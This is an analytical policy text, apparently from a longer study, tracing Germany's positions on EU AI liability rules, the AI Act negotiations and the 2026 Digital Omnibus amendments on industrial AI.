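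The government was more cautious about systems that keep learning after sale. It thought lawmakers should wait until such products were close to the market, so that the rules would fit them. But it supported a review of what "placing on the market" means for products that change through updates. It also asked whether a product is defective from the start if it can learn to do something its maker never intended. If so, the manufacturer would bear much of the risk of self-learning.

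The new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, largely follows the German position on software. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn when they decide whether it is defective, and manufacturers can be liable for faulty or missing updates within their control. The directive departs from the German position on services, because a digital service that a product needs to function can now count as a component. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

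This makes small software companies liable too. Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to recover its losses from that firm, but the victim can still sue either of them.

### The burden of proof

Under the 1985 directive, the injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. That is difficult when nobody can easily see how a system reached its result. The government still wanted to keep the rule unless practical problems had clearly emerged, and asked for empirical research first.

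The government gave two main reasons against reversing the burden of proof. First, if a court could not establish whether a product was defective, the manufacturer would have to pay without proof of the defect that justifies liability. Second, shifting the burden because proof is difficult or expensive would be alien to German law, where a court can appoint an expert in complicated cases. The government admitted that opaque systems pose new challenges for such experts, which weakens its second point. Waiting for evidence could also miss people who never sue because they expect to lose for lack of proof.

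The EU's 2024 directive ties the burden of proof to how difficult proof is, which the German government had opposed. The injured person still bears the burden in principle, but courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. This is milder than a full reversal of the burden.

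### Liability of operators

The Commission had also considered strict liability (liability without fault) for operators of certain risky AI systems. Germany already has such rules for vehicle owners and for aircraft, including drones. The German federal government would generally consider more such rules only where an object is especially dangerous, the manufacturer's liability is insufficient, and people are typically exposed to the danger involuntarily.

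The German government opposed an EU-wide rule for AI because the danger usually comes from the object, not from how it is controlled. A car can kill someone whether a person or a computer is driving. A special regime for AI could subject conventional and autonomous cars to different rules for decades. The government also doubted that a uniform rule would help the single market, since national rules on operators already differed for older technologies without any known serious harm to innovation.

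The argument is convincing for cars and drones. It is less helpful for software with no dangerous conventional counterpart, although much of that software causes financial loss or discrimination, which strict liability often does not cover. The European Parliament took the opposite view in October 2020 and recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI.

The Commission followed neither side completely. Its September 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive contained no strict liability for operators, only a plan to review the question later. It would have helped people who sue over someone's fault by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. Germany had wanted to leave such questions to national law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would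 withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

National law therefore still governs these claims, as Germany had wanted. Suppose a retailer's AI tool ranks a job applicant low because of her sex. The new Product Liability Directive does not help her, since it covers injury, property damage and data loss but not discrimination. German equal treatment law shifts the burden of proof to the retailer once she shows facts that suggest discrimination. The AI Act entitles her to an explanation from the retailer of the tool's role in the decision, but not to the tool maker's records. A court could have ordered the maker to disclose those records under the withdrawn directive.

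## Germany's reaction to the April 2021 proposal

The CDU/CSU-led government that wrote the 2020 statement never gave a formal opinion on the AI Act proposal. The CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag later asked the new government, in a parliamentary question, where it saw a need to change its predecessor's positions. In its September reply, the Bundesregierung (2022) said that the previous government had left the formal opinion to the new one because of the 2021 election.

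### What the missing opinion means

Even without a formal opinion, ministers could comment on the draft, and German officials could speak when the member states discussed it in the Council.

Governments could also comment in writing before they had settled their positions. The deadline for comments on the first 29 articles and four of the annexes was 26 October 2021, a month after the German election and the day the new Bundestag first met. In the Council of the EU's *DK comments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Denmark called its remarks preliminary and reserved the right to add more. Such working papers circulate only among officials, so Germany may have given its views in Brussels despite the lack of a formal opinion.

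The election plausibly explains the gap, since German ministries need time to agree. In March 2021, according to the Bundesregierung, they were still working on a preliminary opinion on the Data Governance Act, which the Commission had proposed the previous November. The Commission published the AI Act proposal only five months before the election. The old government could still have issued an opinion, since it stayed in office until 8 December, more than seven months after the proposal. But the CDU/CSU and the SPD spent much of that time campaigning against each other, which presumably made agreement harder.

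### The last position before the proposal

The Economics Ministry's letter to the Bundesrat of 9 March 2021 sets out the old government's last agreed position before the draft AI Act appeared. The federal government wanted a coherent European policy that would give firms legal certainty and avoid overregulation. It suggested combining specific requirements with general principles for trustworthy AI, and supplementing them with technical standards. It also wanted existing law, whether general or sector-specific, to keep governing the matters it already covered.

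The government did not repeat its requests for more than two risk levels or for a broad definition. This is weak evidence that it had changed its mind, because it was replying point by point to a resolution on digital sovereignty. The sentence on existing law became more important later, when Germany argued over AI in machines.

### The federal states' opinion

On 17 September 2021, nine days before the federal election, the Bundesrat (2021), which represents the federal states, adopted an opinion with more than 50 points on the proposal. The federal government must take such an opinion into account in the Council of the EU, but is not normally bound by it.

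The states welcomed the risk-based approach, in which they distinguished three classes (unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk), and considered this division appropriate in principle. However, they thought the high-risk class was too broad in some places and too narrow in others.

German critics considered the proposal's high-risk class too wide because almost any small search or sorting function could fall into it if it served a listed purpose. They also feared that practically all software-based medical devices would count as high-risk. They suggested judging medical AI by whether it merely supports patients and staff or largely replaces what people do.

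The German states considered the high-risk class too narrow to protect consumers. They wanted to add scoring systems that decide who gets health insurance, medical services or housing. They also mentioned customer profiles that determine who is offered holiday accommodation or transport. They proposed a separate risk class for real-time remote biometric identification, pointing out that the Commission's supposed ban allowed it under certain conditions.

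The Bundesrat contradicted itself on the definition of AI. It called a broad definition unproblematic, because classifying a system as AI has no consequences by itself, but then asked to limit the definition to systems that learn by themselves, which would have excluded expert systems. The contradiction probably arose because the Bundesrat votes on its committees' recommendations point by point.

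Its most concrete request was to delete "statistical approaches" from the list of AI techniques. It argued that otherwise even calculating an average or using the ordinary methods of official statistics could count as AI. This was close to what Bitkom wanted and far from the federal government's position in 2020.

The states also asked the federal government to protect SMEs from unreasonable burdens and to look for further help with conformity assessment. Because small firms often lack data, they suggested letting an AI service provider confirm that the data requirements had been met. To show what was at stake, they cited a study by the Commission and the European Investment Bank, which estimated a yearly investment shortfall of €4 billion to €8 billion for European AI start-ups and SMEs compared with the USA and China. The study counted about 2,500 such firms in the USA and about 1,000 each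 in China and the EU. This gap predates the AI Act, so the figures are a reason for caution but do not measure the proposal's cost.

Some of the states' requests conflicted with this concern for small firms. The states wanted outside bodies, rather than the makers, to check high-risk systems as a rule wherever serious harm was possible. Such checks are more independent but usually cost more. The states also warned that there might be too few of these bodies, as had already happened with medical devices.

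The Commission replied on 20 December 2021. In the European Commission's *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zu dem Beschluss des Bundesrates* (2021), it was polite but promised little:

| The states' point | The Commission's reply |
|---|---|
| Delete "statistical approaches" | It would take the concern into account |
| Narrow the high-risk class, but add more scoring systems | It would examine both |
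| More checks by outside bodies | Possible later if self-assessment proves inadequate |
| Protect SMEs | The draft already offers sandboxes and fees that take SMEs into account |
| Do not force long-used systems off the market | Older systems are covered only if their design or purpose changes significantly |
| Ban manipulation that causes economic harm | The law on unfair commercial practices already covers this |
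| Motor vehicles are largely left out | AI requirements will reach them through later vehicle rules |

### The new government's programme

A coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP took office on 8 December 2021. The federal government later described the few lines on the AI Act in its coalition agreement as decisive for its position. The parties supported the Act and a multi-level, risk-based approach. They wanted to protect digital civil rights, define liability rules and avoid advance regulation that hinders innovation. They also wanted EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces and automated scoring of people by the state.

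The commitment to several levels matched the 2020 statement but resolved little, because the Commission's draft already had them. The phrase on advance regulation was more ambiguous. It could mean that the coalition opposed all pre-launch requirements as a hindrance to innovation, or only those that hinder it unnecessarily. The AI Act proposal depended on pre-launch requirements for high-risk systems.

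The new coalition was much clearer on biometrics than the old government, which had taken no final position in 2020. It also went further than the Commission, whose proposed ban covered only real-time identification by law enforcement and allowed exceptions.

On 1 April 2022, *KI-Verordnung* (Zimmermann and Marvi, 2022) set out further requests to the government from the parliamentary group of the SPD, one of the governing parties. These requests did not represent the government's position. The group called social scoring and biometric identification in public spaces red lines. It wanted a public register showing where AI is in use, especially in public administration. It also wanted a right to have decisions explained and corrected, and a national supervisory authority at an early stage.

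Within the government, the Economics Ministry (by then BMWK) and the Justice Ministry jointly led the negotiations. The Ministry for Digital and Transport represented the agreed German position when telecommunications ministers met in the Council.

### The answers of 2022

The German government first explained its view of the draft in detail in May 2022, in *Geplante EU-Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für die Anwendung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, its reply to a parliamentary question from the far-right AfD. The government supported the risk-based approach "in principle" but was still examining individual cases and sectors. It considered four points central to progress among the member states: the scope of the law, the definition of an AI system, the extent of the bans and the extent of the high-risk class.

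The AfD asked how many AI systems in use would be high-risk under the proposal. The government quoted the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 percent and said it had no figures of its own, though it was a year into the negotiations and weighing the burden on German firms.

The government's clearest answer was about recruitment. The AfD had suggested that a well-trained algorithm might be fairer than a human resources manager. The government agreed with the Commission that recruitment tools are high-risk because faulty training data, for example, can lead to wrong or discriminatory decisions. It thought these tools should have to meet the high-risk requirements and pass a conformity assessment before launch. It therefore evidently did not read the coalition agreement as rejecting all regulation before launch.

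The government's reply on biometrics was less consistent. It agreed in principle with the Commission's classification of biometric systems, which allowed some biometric recognition in public spaces, but it also repeated the coalition's demand to exclude such recognition. When the AfD asked about border crossings and searches for suspects, the government referred to its previous answers. It did explain that contactless payment is not remote identification, because the system does not pick out an unsuspecting person from a distance.

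The government also supported the transparency duties in principle. It thought that only one of the AfD's five examples, a customer service chatbot, would need a label for interacting with people. It also thought that an AI-generated film scene would need a label if it passed for real footage, unless the label interfered with artistic freedom.

The government said less in September 2022, when it gave a single answer to 14 of the CDU/CSU's 37 questions, including those on the definition of AI, the scope, the high-risk class and biometrics. The Czech presidency of the Council had requested written comments on 20 July. The German ministries were still agreeing a position, and the government did not want to anticipate the outcome. One of the 14 questions concerned recruitment tools, which the government had answered in May, so the shared answer does not mean that it had changed its mind. However,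 sixteen months after the proposal, Germany still had no agreed position on the definition to announce.

One of the unanswered questions suggests that the CDU/CSU had also changed its position. The party group asked whether the government would press for a test of high risk that combined sector, use, severity and probability. In 2020, the government led by the CDU/CSU had wanted the Commission to rethink a test based on sector and use because it might miss dangerous systems. Requiring systems to meet more conditions would mean that even fewer counted as high-risk.

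When asked, the German government did not say whether the relief for SMEs was enough, but it reported that the latest compromise text would extend this relief to medium-sized firms. It also declined to name a national supervisor until the duties in the Act were final.

### From voting for the Act to amending it

Germany voted for the finished AI Act in 2024. Less than a year later, the CDU/CSU and the SPD were considering changes to the Act while negotiating a new coalition. According to Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government’s bid to water down AI Act* (2025), a leaked memo showed that they wanted a more "innovation-friendly" Act, and German AI start-ups supported them.

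In an October 2025 position paper, the new government proposed abolishing the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, in which public bodies and some companies, before using a high-risk system, examine how it could affect people's rights. The government considered the impact assessment under data protection law sufficient. In November, at a summit in Berlin, Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger and France's minister for AI both backed a delay to the Act. Euronews (2025) quoted Wildberger: "We do not rule out ex ante all the risks." He wanted companies to build products first and then look very seriously at whether they were safe.

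Taken literally, the minister's summit remark is hard to reconcile with the government's 2022 view that recruitment tools need a check in advance, though such remarks are less precise than agreed texts. In its written position of April 2026, the government said it wanted to simplify the rules without lowering the level of protection.

That text, which the Digital Ministry sent to the Bundesrat on 21 April, lists Germany's aims since the Commission proposed its "Digital Omnibus" amendments to the AI Act in November 2025. The government wanted to clarify or delete some uses on the high-risk list and to keep national authorities in charge of supervising AI in security agencies. It also regularly asked the Commission to revise its guidelines on the definition of AI to make clear that the Act does not cover simple statistical models such as linear or logistic regression.

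The government nearly reversed its position on the definition. In 2020 it wanted to include as many applications as possible, but in 2026 it wanted to specifically exclude the method banks use to score borrowers. The federal states had asked for a very similar exclusion in 2021.

### Industrial AI and the Digital Omnibus

The main dispute in 2026 was about AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Annex I of the AI Act divides these laws into two sections. For a product under Section A, such as a machine or a medical device, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product's own law. For a product under Section B, such as a car, most of the Act does not apply, and the EU has to write AI requirements into the product's own law instead.

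ZVEI, the association of Germany's electrical and digital industry, argued in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026) for merging Section A into Section B, which it said would spare makers of industrial robots and other products a costly double check. The complaint is more convincing about requirements than about inspections, because makers can already show compliance with both the AI Act and product law through the existing procedure for their product. They still have to work out how the two sets of rules fit together, and the standards for doing so were late.

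Germany's demands grew during the negotiations. In February 2026, Germany and nine other countries, including France, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked for more realistic deadlines and clarity on how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. Reuters' *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026) reported that Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised on 19 April, at the Hannover Messe industrial fair, to push for lighter regulation and "where possible, to exempt industrial AI". The government's text of 21 April was more restrained. It asked for an end to double regulation and for conformity checks under the usual sectoral procedures, partly to avoid bottlenecks at the outside bodies that carry out the checks.

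Merz faced opposition within his own coalition. SPD members of parliament wrote to German MEPs, urging them to reject changes that would weaken the Act's framework. They argued that exemptions for individual sectors could create inconsistencies and reduce protection, particularly for consumers, according to CADE Project's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*, which summarises a Euractiv report.

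The other member states did not follow Chancellor Merz either. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported on 23 April that the Council had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI, but the European Parliament wanted to move sectoral laws from Section A to Section B. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, the talks broke down over this at around two in the morning. On this question, Merz was closer to the Parliament than to the Council, where his government sits.

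In early May the two sides agreed to move only machinery and to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as biometrics and critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A Reuters report republished by the BHRRC, a human rights organisation, linked the exclusion of machinery to calls from Siemens and the Dutch company ASML. For other products, Agence Europe described a weaker mechanism that lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where a sectoral law already contains similar ones. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

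Machinery will eventually have to meet the high-risk requirements. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Commission must add them to the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028, including the rules on quality management, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents. A robot maker will then have one main legal text to follow instead of two, but much of the content should be the same. How much lighter the burden becomes depends on what the Commission writes.

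Germany's position on product law changed between 2020 and 2026, though less than Chancellor Merz's speech suggests. In its 2020 statement, the government preferred a single product safety act for all sectors, with exceptions for particular ones. But it already wanted products to keep their existing conformity assessment procedures, and its March 2021 letter took a similar position. By 2026, Merz wanted such exceptions to be the norm for industry.

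The European Commission had given the main argument against this sectoral approach in its 2021 reply to the federal states, though the immediate subject was security agencies. It wrote that the same software can serve many purposes, and that different definitions or requirements in each sector would be hard to justify. A small firm that sells image recognition software for both factory robots and medical scanners could now face this problem. Its robot customers will need to comply with the machinery regulation, while its medical customers must still comply with both the AI Act and medical device law. The sectoral approach benefits machine builders, but this supplier has to follow both sets of rules.
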